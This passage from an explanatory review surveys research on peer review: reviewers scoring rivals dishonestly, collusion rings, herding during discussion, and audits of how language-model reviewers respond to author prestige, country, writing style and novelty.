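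The size of the gain depends mostly on how many papers compete for the place. Yuchen Li, Xintong Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, assume that a freed place is equally likely to go to any of the rejected papers. On this assumption, a reviewer whose only paper would otherwise be rejected has the following chances at a conference that accepts 30 per cent of papers:

| Papers competing for the same places | Rejected papers | Chance that the freed place goes to the reviewer |
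|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 14% |
| 100 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.014% |

These chances assume the reviewer has got a paper rejected, and one low score often won't do that because other reviewers also score the paper. If a low score works one time in five, the reviewer's chance of gaining a place from a single dishonest review is about 3 per cent with 10 papers and 0.003 per cent with 10,000. A reviewer whose own paper is just below the acceptance cutoff has more to gain than these averages suggest, but usually can't know in advance that the paper is there.

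If a conference reserves places for each research area, a reviewer with a paper in an area of 100 submissions competes only within that area, however many papers the conference receives in total. The temptation to score competing papers unfairly low is much stronger at a small workshop, especially since one person may review several of them.

A rival might also want to delay a paper to publish the same discovery first. This motive can exist at a conference of any size, because even a very large one may have only two groups working on a particular problem.

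### Rules that make rivalry matter more

When a conference recruits its authors as reviewers, most reviewers have papers competing with the ones they judge. Machine-learning conferences receive so many submissions that they increasingly rely on authors to review them. According to Yuchen Li and colleagues, ICLR 2027 requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. The conference considers authors qualified to review only if they have had papers accepted at major conferences.

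The researchers simulated conferences in which each author tried to get as many papers accepted as possible in the current and later rounds. Reviewers could give a score two levels below their honest one, at a small risk of an audit and a temporary ban. When everyone could submit the same number of papers, reviewers gave dishonestly low scores 10 per cent of the time. When authors' past scores determined how many papers they could submit, a low score also limited how often a rival could compete in future. Under that rule, reviewers gave dishonestly low scores 61 per cent of the time, and the total quality of accepted papers fell by 13.5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent when everyone had the same limit.

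In a simulation with rules like ICLR's, dishonest reviewing also favoured established authors, who had already qualified as reviewers, because newcomers couldn't retaliate. Established authors' acceptance rate per paper was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' when reviewers were honest, and 2.7 points higher when reviewers could both mark down rivals and collude with allies.

These results follow from assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Real reviewers may refuse to cheat, worry about their reputation with the editor, or not think cheating is worth the trouble. At a large conference, most reviewers could gain very little from it. But a few dishonest reviewers may be enough to cause harm. Yuchen Li and colleagues cite an earlier model by Thurner and Hanel (2011), in which a small share of referees who reject papers better than their own pushes the quality of accepted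 work towards the average.

### Detecting dishonest scores

A reviewer who marks down rivals is hard to catch, because an honest reviewer may dislike the same papers. But a conference can look for a pattern across many reviews. If reviewers repeatedly rank strong competing papers lower than other readers do, but only when this helps their own work, honest disagreement becomes a less convincing explanation.

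In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) developed a statistical test to detect strategic manipulation when people rank some of their peers' work and the organisers combine the rankings. They proved that the test rarely raises a false alarm. It also performed well at detecting real manipulation in data from an experiment they ran, which led participants to rank one another strategically.

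The experiment shows that people will manipulate rankings when the setting encourages it, and that the manipulation can be detected. It wasn't designed to measure how often scientists do this to one another's papers. Researchers also have more to lose than experimental participants, and may tell themselves that a low score reflects high standards, so any manipulation could follow different patterns.

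### Preventing reviewers from helping their own papers

Organisers can remove the incentive to mark down rivals by making sure a reviewer's scores never affect the reviewer's own paper. They usually do this by dividing participants into groups.

Suppose 100 authors each submit one paper to a conference with 30 places. The organisers split the authors into two groups of 50 and reserve 15 places for each group before reviewing starts. Each author reviews only papers from the other group. The organisers then accept the 15 highest-scoring papers from each group.

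A reviewer in group A can still unfairly get a paper from group B rejected, but the free place will go to another paper from group B, so the reviewer's own chances don't change. Without the reserved places, the method would fail, because if the organisers accepted the best 30 papers overall, everyone in group A could gain by giving group B low scores.

Reserving places for each group can be unfair. If the organisers divide the authors into two groups at random, the 30 best papers will rarely split exactly into 15 and 15. When one group has 17 of them, two miss out, and two weaker papers from the other group take their places. By a rough calculation, about two of the 30 best papers will miss out on average, even if every review is perfectly accurate.

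The method can also rule out the best reviewer for a paper, who may be in the same group as its author. This happens about half the time with two random groups and about a tenth of the time with ten. But with ten groups, each has just ten papers and three places. On average, about five of the 30 best papers would miss out on a place, because the share of strong papers varies more between small groups.

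Organisers can do better than a random division. If two specialists are the best reviewers for each other's papers, the organisers should put them in different groups. This isn't always possible. When three specialists are each other's best reviewers, dividing them into two groups leaves at least two together, unable to review each other's papers. Dividing participants by field would be worst, because nobody could review work in their own field.

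*Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) presents fast algorithms for assigning reviewers so that nobody can improve their own result by misreporting scores, while keeping as much reviewer expertise as possible. The paper gives mathematical guarantees about the quality of the match and tests the algorithms on data from a real conference.

Joint papers complicate the division further. An author with papers in both groups can't review for either without affecting competitors, so the organisers have to keep all of an author's papers in the same group, along with the co-authors' other papers. In a field where most people have collaborated, chains of co-authors may put almost everyone in one group.

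The method removes only the gain from freeing a place. It doesn't stop reviewers from favouring their own school of thought, delaying a rival in the other group, or agreeing with someone in that group to praise each other's papers.

### Reviewers who collude

Organisers have reported that some reviewers at computer science conferences form collusion rings, agreeing to support one another's papers. A ring succeeds only if its members get to review each other's papers, which depends on how the conference assigns them.

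Suppose that each paper gets four randomly chosen reviewers, and its author belongs to a collusion ring of five and so has four allies. The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is about 15 per cent in a pool of 100 people, but only 0.16 per cent in a pool of 10,000. Under random assignment, then, a large conference protects against collusion as well as reducing the gain from marking down rivals.

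Many conferences let reviewers bid for papers, however, because people are more useful when they read work they understand. Ring members can bid for one another's papers. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, and the author has *m* allies, the chance that at least one of them gets the paper is at least

1 − (1 − π)^*m*

The formula doesn't include the number of other reviewers, so a larger conference offers no extra protection. In a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. If each ally's bid has a 10 per cent chance of being granted, a paper gets at least one friendly reviewer about 87 per cent of the time.

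Yuchen Li and colleagues simulated this ring in a pool of 10,000 reviewers. With random assignment, collusion got 0.243 per cent of the ring's papers accepted that would otherwise have failed. This rose to 42.7 per cent when the conference granted 10 per cent of allies' bids, and to 71 per cent when it granted 30 per cent. The high figures depend on all the members bidding for one another's papers and always giving them the top score, a pattern real organisers might notice.

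Collusion can also give reviewers more reason to mark down outsiders. If each member of a ring of five has one rejected paper, a place freed by a dishonest review is five times as likely to go to someone in the ring as to one particular member, while the risk of getting caught is the same. But when rings of different sizes competed in the simulations, members of rings of up to five did worse than if nobody had colluded, because larger rings took their places.

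To keep a ring of 20 colluding reviewers from getting a friendly reviewer for more than a tenth of its papers, a conference would have to grant each bid less than 0.55 per cent of the time. It can do this by capping the probability that any reviewer gets a given paper. But the cap also applies to honest specialists, so some papers will go to people who know less about them.

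## Does discussion among reviewers correct errors or spread them?

Many conferences and funders ask reviewers to score a submission alone, then let them read each other's reviews, discuss the work and change their scores. A reviewer may change a score because a colleague noticed a missing control group, which corrects an error. But a reviewer may also change it because it is uncomfortable to be the only person who disliked the paper, which can spread an error.

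Suppose three reviewers score a paper 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and after discussion all of them give it a 7. The third reviewer may have overlooked an appendix that answered their main objection. Or they may have found a real flaw and been unwilling to defend the point against two colleagues. The final scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the agreement alone whether discussion corrected an error or spread one.

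Another reviewer's score is also evidence, even without reasons. If two equally competent reviewers give a paper 4 and 6, each has some reason to think it deserves about 5. Reviewers who move towards other people's opinions are therefore herding only if they move further than those opinions justify.

### Who speaks first

Herding makes a group less accurate because early opinions count more than once. Suppose three equally reliable reviewers speak in turn, and each later speaker moves halfway towards the average of the scores already announced. The first speaker's impression then makes up 62 per cent of the group's average instead of a third, so the group is only about as accurate as two independent reviewers.

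Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for this effect at the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed close to the borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random 755 of these, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers helped ensure that the same kinds of people took part in both groups. Nobody told the reviewers about the experiment.

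| | Most favourable reviewer asked to open | Least favourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable reviewer did open | 53% | 9% |
| Least favourable reviewer did open | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score (1 to 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Papers with favourable openers were accepted slightly less often than those with critical openers, whereas herding towards the first speaker would have raised their acceptance rate. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 points worse to 1 point better. The requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44 per cent of papers, so the interval for the effect of the opener is wider. By a rough calculation, a favourable opener instead of a critical one raised the chance of acceptance by 2 points at most.

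Earlier laboratory studies found that the first solution someone proposes strongly predicts a group's decision. But Stelmakh and colleagues point out that people in those studies usually chose whether to speak first, and those who spoke first may have been more assertive. In one experiment that picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence.

ICML's reviewers still converged. The spread of scores for each paper fell by about a fifth, whoever opened the discussion, while the average score across all papers hardly changed. This would happen if every reviewer moved partway towards the others, since the moves up and down would cancel out. A conference that ranks papers by average score would then reach the same decisions as before, but the area chair would see less disagreement than there really was.

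The reviewers had written their own reviews and could read everyone else's before the discussion began. The experiment therefore tested whether the order of speaking mattered, but not whether reading the other reviews had already changed the reviewers' minds.

### Scores without reasons

*Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019) tested how reviewers respond to other people's scores when they can't see the arguments behind them. The researchers recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and always placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own. Only the original scores counted towards the awards.

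Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47 per cent of reviews, usually by one point, and in all but one case towards the invented ones. In a control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none of the 30 reviews changed. It made no difference whether the invented scores supposedly came from life scientists or data scientists.

Nobody had noticed anything new about the proposals, so these changes could correct an error only by luck. The reviewers were also anonymous to one another, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment. But they believed that several colleagues had read the same proposal and disagreed with them, which a sensible person would give some weight. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that, on a standard statistical model, nearly all of the reviewers should have changed their scores. By that standard they were too stubborn, even though the small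 changes they made would have taken awards away from about two-thirds of the winning proposals.

After adjustment for career stage, confidence and other differences, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 23 points). The gap was larger when fewer of a proposal's reviewers were women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 25 percentage points less often than reviewers with ordinary citation records.

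These differences matter because stubborn reviewers have more influence on the result. If one reviewer gives a proposal 4 and another gives it 8, the average is 6. If the first then raises their score to 5 and the second doesn't move, the average rises to 6.5. This would be an improvement if the stubborn reviewers were more accurate, but there was no sign that they were. Men's and women's original scores were about equally far from the average of the other reviewers, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer to that average than anyone else's.

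### Why criticism carries more weight

In the same experiment, reviewers lowered very high scores 64 per cent of the time but raised very low ones only 24 per cent of the time. The researchers couldn't randomise whether reviewers at the ends of the scale saw higher or lower scores from others, because only one was possible. They could do so for reviewers who had given middling scores, and those reviewers changed their scores almost equally often whether they saw higher or lower ones.

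The gap at the ends of the scale may have a reasonable explanation. A reviewer who gives the lowest score may have found a fatal flaw, and the flaw remains even if others score the paper higher. But if a reviewer gives the highest score because they found nothing wrong, lower scores from others suggest they missed something.

Lane and colleagues provide better evidence that critical scores have more influence than favorable ones. Their first experiment used the same competition that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, but the second was new and involved 92 evaluators and 50 proposals for research on the microbes that live in the human body, with awards of up to $50,000. In both experiments, evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

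In the second experiment, evaluators also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores tended to describe further weaknesses in the proposal. Those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about their confidence in their own judgement or their wish to be consistent with other reviewers.

So evaluators seem to change their scores for both reasons, but the two are hard to separate. The weaknesses they found on a second reading may have been real, even though they went looking because an experimenter had shown them lower scores. Seeing higher scores didn't lead them to look for strengths in the same way. A proposal can therefore lose points for faults that reviewers would also have found in its rivals if they had looked as hard.

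This disadvantages proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose one proposal gets 6, 6 and 6, and another gets 8, 6 and 4. If the highest score then falls by a point and the lowest doesn't change, the second proposal's average drops from 6 to 5.7, and it ranks below the first even without a rule that rejects proposals for one low score.

Less favourable reviewers may also be more likely to join the discussion. At ICML, the least favourable reviewer joined the discussion of about 85 per cent of papers, compared with 79 per cent for the most favourable.

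### What authors' replies change

At many computer science conferences, authors can answer their reviewers in a rebuttal before the final decision. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared 3,870 reviews before and after this stage at ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Reviewers raised their overall score in 245 cases, lowered it in 248 and left it unchanged in the other 3,377. The scores that rose had averaged 2.7 out of 6 before the rebuttal, and those that fell had averaged 4.2.

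The researchers then tried to predict which scores would rise, fall or stay the same. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, always guessing "no change" scored 0.30. Predictions based on features of the authors' response, such as its length, politeness and detail, scored 0.34. Predictions based on the reviewers' initial scores reached 0.53, and adding the response raised this only to 0.54. The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores.

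Gao and colleagues attribute this to conformity. But a reviewer who scores a paper far below everyone else is also more likely to have misunderstood it, so the gap between scores would predict changes even if reviewers revised only for good reasons. The study's measures of author responses were also crude. The programs that rated politeness and persuasiveness were trained on websites and online debates and couldn't detect whether a response answered an objection, so they would have rated a one-sentence rebuttal as weak even if it settled the matter.

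Rebuttals look more effective in *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), which reports that scores rose after about 18 per cent of rebuttals. Scores rose for about 3 per cent of the reviews that authors didn't answer. However, authors probably reply less often when they think a paper has no chance of acceptance, which would produce a gap like this even if rebuttals persuaded nobody.

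Neither study randomized which reviewers saw a rebuttal. At ACL, reviewers also got access to the authors' response and the other reviews at the same stage, so it is hard to know which caused any change.

### Panels that agree with themselves

Researchers can learn more by giving the same proposal to several panels. If discussion helps people find the right answer, separate panels should move closer to each other as well as agreeing more internally. In this invented example, they do only the second:

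| | Scores before discussion | Average | Scores after discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| Panel B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Each panel would leave the room confident of its verdict, although the proposal's fate now depends on which panel it went to.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, found something similar in mock panels modelled on those of the NIH. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications. Each application had three assigned reviewers per panel. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other but different panels agreed less, although the researchers had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together.

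*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Agreement rose from 0.08 among individual reviewers to 0.67 within panels, but was −0.05 between panels.

Part of the agreement within panels comes from the rules. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and everyone else is expected to stay within that range or tell the panel if they don't. The low agreement between panels is also less alarming given that all the applications eventually won funding, some after revision. When every proposal is fairly good, even careful reviewers will struggle to rank them consistently.

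Pier and colleagues think the panels' scores diverged partly because of how members talked about the scoring scale. A member might tell a colleague that their comments sounded harsher than their score. Through such remarks, each panel could develop its own idea of what a 2 or a 3 means. If this were the only cause, a funder could correct for it by comparing how each panel ranked its applications. But scores might also diverge because one panel happened to include a member who spotted a serious flaw, in which case the discussion would have corrected an error in that panel only.

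Two other studies compared separate groups and also found no gain in reliability from discussion. Pier and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogelholm and others, who randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 Finnish applications. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and others in which pairs of doctors assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion made the doctors in each pair agree more with each other, but not with other pairs.

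Discussion is likely to change scores less when reviewers already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, found that reviewers' independent scores were usually close to each other and to the score they agreed on at a meeting.

### What organisers can change

The simplest safeguard is to collect independent scores first and keep them, so that decision-makers can see how much reviewers disagreed before discussion. Reviewers in the ICML, ACL and medical school studies did score the work alone first, but none of these studies compared this with letting reviewers hear other opinions before forming their own. The case for scoring independently first therefore rests mainly on a mathematical argument about herding. Choosing reviewers differently may not remove much disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers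 disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise were mostly only weakly associated with how much they disagreed.

In a large randomised test at ICML, the order in which reviewers spoke made little difference, but grant panels may be different. Most members of an NIH panel hear the three assigned reviewers announce their scores before scoring an application themselves, and *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the members' scores as anchored to those numbers. A funder could ask the assigned reviewers to explain an application's strengths and weaknesses first, and to reveal their scores only after everyone else has written one down.

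The medical school experiments show that sharing scores changes verdicts, but they didn't test sharing reasons without scores. Gao and colleagues suggest going further and hiding reviewers from each other completely, so that each responds only to the authors and the area chair reads everything. Nobody at ACL tried this. It would prevent conformity, but it would also stop a reviewer from telling the others about a fatal flaw, and the area chair may not know enough to judge who is right.

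An experiment could measure both effects. Organisers could plant an error in a manuscript and give one member of each group a review that points out the error and also makes a plausible but false criticism. Some groups would share only scores, some only comments, and some both. If discussion corrects errors, the other reviewers should accept the valid criticism and reject the false one. If they accept the two criticisms equally often, they are going along with their colleague.

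## Do language models that judge papers and texts show the same biases?

Language models learn to predict text from human writing, which includes plenty of praise for famous scientists and universities, so they might reproduce the biases of human reviewers when they review papers. But a model has no friends, rivals or competing papers to influence its review, so a similar pattern of scores could have a different cause.

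### How far language-model reviewing has gone

The conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one clearly labelled review by a language model, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

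In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the model's reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The model's largest advantage was in finding technical errors, though respondents also thought it made more errors of its own and overemphasised minor issues. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers and organisers said the model's review had changed their view of the paper.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026. The human reviewers were well-paid experts working for a Harvard service that helps academics improve their drafts. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample. King and Worthington conclude that Claude's reviews were better on every criterion they measured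 and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

They also mention two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 *BMJ Open* articles. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated models' reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria.

Both AAAI-26 and the Harvard service hid the authors' names, so neither can show whether seeing them would have changed the reviews. A model could find more errors than a human reviewer and still score papers by famous authors too generously.

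### Adding a famous name or university

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. They first asked the models to rate 1,220 anonymised economics papers, including 120 written by language models. All four tended to give better ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals, so they could tell stronger papers from weaker ones to some extent.

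The identity audit used 330 of the papers, each in 27 versions. Twenty versions carried the name of a leading economist or an invented person, six carried the name of a university, and one was anonymous. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher, on a six-point scale, under a leading male economist's name than with no name. This gap was larger than the one between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous economists, but Claude didn't. All four rated papers more highly when they carried the name of MIT or Harvard.

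Invented names made no significant difference compared with no name. This result partly resembles that of Huber and colleagues' experiment, which gave stronger evidence that fame helps than that obscurity hurts. But the invented people had no academic position, so the audit doesn't show how the models would treat a little-known economist.

Three of the models rated papers by leading women below papers by leading men. The comparison used only five names of each sex, so the difference could reflect how famous those particular people are. Papers under invented women's names received no similar penalty.

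Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and February 2025, using only ten papers, all published in *PNAS*. They combined each paper with 40 invented names and four American universities, and repeated every combination 50 times for each of five tasks, such as scoring the paper or deciding whether to reject it. The repetition makes the averages very precise for these papers and universities, but provides little information about others.

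The model's quality scores were lower for Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, than for Harvard and Stanford, by about 1 per cent when it acted as an editor and 0.6 per cent when it acted as a reviewer. It also recommended rejection about half a percentage point more often for the less prestigious pair, but this result was only just significant before any correction for the number of tests. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3 per cent or less. The difference in rejection recommendations between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones.

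Howell and colleagues also report that showing an author's identity cut rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate. Based on their description of the regression, this figure seems to apply to white men at Harvard or Stanford, so the average reduction may have been smaller. The comparison also relies on just 500 anonymous responses.

### Hard and soft ratings

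In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. They attributed each paper to eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the models' scores.

A hard rating is the single score that the model is most likely to give. A soft rating is an average of all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability of giving each one. Suppose a model has a 0.55 chance of giving a paper 6 and a 0.45 chance of giving it 7. Its hard rating is 6, and its soft rating is

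0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 7 = 6.45

If changing the university shifts the chances to 0.60 and 0.40, the hard rating is still 6, but the soft rating falls to 6.40. Soft ratings can therefore show an influence that doesn't appear in hard ratings.

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. These are the results for three of them on papers that ICLR had accepted, in per cent:

| Model and type of rating | Higher-ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tied | Higher-ranked university's share, ignoring ties |
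|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, hard | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 | 74 |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6 | 26.6 | 4.8 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, soft | 56.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 67 |
| QwQ 32B, hard | 22.7 | 9.8 | 67.5 | 70 |
| QwQ 32B, soft | 49.8 | 29.6 | 20.5 | 63 |

Most of the rise from 4.3 to 68.6 per cent for Ministral comes from breaking ties, though Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as evidence of a much stronger hidden bias. Among the comparisons that weren't tied, the higher-ranked university won about equally often with both kinds of rating. For five of the seven models that had soft ratings, it won a smaller share of these comparisons with soft ratings than with hard ones. With soft ratings, a lead of 0.01 also counts as a win, so these percentages don't show how large the bias was.

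A difference of 0.05 points, as in the example, has no effect if a conference uses only hard ratings. If the model draws its score at random according to its probabilities, five more papers in every hundred will get a 7 instead of a 6. If the model is one of four reviewers and the conference averages their scores, the paper's average changes by just over 0.01 points.

The difference matters most when a conference ranks papers by soft ratings that are close together. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top 30 per cent. An extra 0.05 points raises a typical paper's chance of acceptance from 30 to about 32 per cent if the standard deviation is 1, and to 39 per cent if it is 0.2.

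Some hard ratings changed enough to affect decisions. With a higher-ranked university, QwQ changed 21.4 per cent of rejections to acceptances and 3.2 per cent of acceptances to rejections. With a lower-ranked one, the figures were 17.5 and 7.9 per cent. On balance, the university's rank changed the outcome for about four or five papers in every hundred.

The models also gave higher scores to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 publications at leading venues than to those with none. Gender had smaller effects, and their direction varied between models.

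### An audit that found no effect

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that author identity had no effect on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The August 2026 audit used 165 ICLR papers, each shown without names, with highly ranked universities or with invented institutions that sounded small. In that order, Qwen's average scores out of 10 were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Identity also didn't affect how many planted errors the models found.

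However, these models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, while both models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group when they saw only the text. The models may therefore look fair because their scores respond to very little. The small institutions were also fictitious, so the models couldn't have learned anything about their reputations.

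Alharbi's results conflict with the other audits less than the conclusions suggest. The gaps between universities can be put on roughly the same scale:

| Audit | Models | Papers | Approximate gap on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | 1 | 10 | At most 0.1 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues, hard ratings | 9 | 252 | From less than 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Alharbi | 2 | 165 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

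The figure in the middle row could be too low, because it's calculated as if scores that weren't tied always differed by one point. Even so, all three audits are consistent with a small average advantage for famous universities. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a much larger advantage for famous economists in some models. Similarly, a Nobel laureate's name had a large effect on human reviewers in one experiment, while a university's name had almost none in another.

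None of these four audits tested a model released in 2026, and even Alharbi's models were older than the papers they reviewed, which were submitted in September 2025. The results may not apply to newer models, because a model that judges the text more accurately can rely less on reputation, but may also have more information about individual researchers.

### Whether the cause is the same

Every identity audit uses the same text under different names. This doesn't rule out statistical discrimination, because the text alone may leave a paper's quality uncertain. The identical text in Howell and colleagues' audit therefore doesn't support their claim that prestige can't have been useful evidence.

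In their second, more informative experiment, they asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure (a permanent post) more often to people at the prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. It also gave tenure to 54.6 per cent of the men and 31.1 per cent of the women, while the national figures are 53.7 and 40.8 per cent. A reviewer with beliefs this inaccurate would misuse reputation even if it combined the evidence correctly. But a different model reviewed the papers, and the CVs reflect beliefs about tenure, not about the quality of research.

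Some reviews in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit mentioned the university directly. One treated an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as "a good sign", and another suggested that the University of Lagos might lack resources. This looks like statistical discrimination, but a model's written explanation isn't necessarily the reason for its score.

### Country and income

In several audits, a university's prestige is hard to separate from its country. The lower-ranked universities in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit included Gondar in Ethiopia, which they compared with MIT. Gemma rated economics papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa lower than anonymous papers, but these universities are also less prominent in economics than MIT. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by using only American universities.

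*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, August 2026) varied the country directly, but in a different task. Five models played a professor who could send an article, dataset or CV to only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South, a broad group of mostly poorer countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81 per cent and GPT-4o 75 per cent. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so only 30 and 15 per cent of the time.

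The larger models seem to have responded to income. They nearly always chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda. The study also counted rich Gulf states such as Qatar and Kuwait as part of the Global South, but GPT-4o chose people from these states only about a quarter of the time. The preference was weak or absent when both countries had equal incomes.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened when researchers emailed real academics, who were less likely to send articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. But the models' result doesn't show that the larger models would favour papers from poorer countries, because someone's need is a good reason to send them a dataset but not to rate their methods more highly. In a pilot, the models also approved every request when they didn't have to choose between two people.

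### Awkward English and cautious English

The best evidence on newer models concerns writing style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 anonymised ICLR papers in styles typical of native and non-native English speakers, without adding grammatical mistakes. They also made a confident and a cautious version of each paper. Six models, including GPT-5.5, then reviewed the rewritten papers.

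Native-sounding English made little difference to the scores. GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher for 17 per cent of papers and the non-native version higher for 14 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly favoured the non-native version, but none of the six models showed a statistically significant preference. To check that their method could detect a preference, the researchers told models to give substantial weight to style, and native-sounding papers then did much better.

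Non-native English style therefore doesn't seem to be a large problem for these models, at least when the grammar is correct. The experiment didn't test the error-filled prose that human reviewers often complain about. The researchers cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native English, so the models may be less biased than people here.

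Confidence had a much larger effect. This table shows the results for the three commercial models, in per cent of papers:

| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

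Some of these differences are random, especially for Gemini, whose scores varied considerably when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. But all six models significantly favoured the confident versions.

The models penalise caution more than they reward confidence. The original papers had 1.5 cautious expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious versions had 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. Sounding more confident would therefore help an author who writes normally much less than the table suggests.

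The models may not have been wrong to respond to cautious wording. "The method improves accuracy" makes a stronger claim than "the method may improve accuracy", and a reader might reasonably suspect that the second claim has weaker evidence behind it. But the researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the evidence and the scope of the claims, and automated checks suggested that it mostly did. A reviewer who checked the results closely should therefore have given both versions similar marks for their methods. Human reviewers might also respond to confident wording, but the experiment didn't test them.

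### Novelty

A model with no bias against novel work might still undervalue it because it can't recognise novelty. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) asked GPT-4o to referee papers presented at two finance meetings in 2024, then checked which of them the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to be published, after adjusting for the authors' reputations.

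The model's judgements of whether papers were correct and well written predicted publication, but its judgements of their originality and significance did not. The same was true for accounting papers and for GPT-5, and instructing GPT-4o in a guide to consider a paper's importance didn't help.

This isn't evidence that models penalise novelty, because a model could score original papers at random without scoring them low. Human editors and referees also decide the outcome, so if they undervalue novelty, a model that identified it correctly might still fail to predict what they publish.

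A conference that relied on a model unable to recognise novelty could harm novel work, even if the model wasn't biased against it. Editors at the journal *Cell* favoured novel papers over others with similar reviews, and novel papers would lose that advantage if such a model replaced the editors.

### Cited authority

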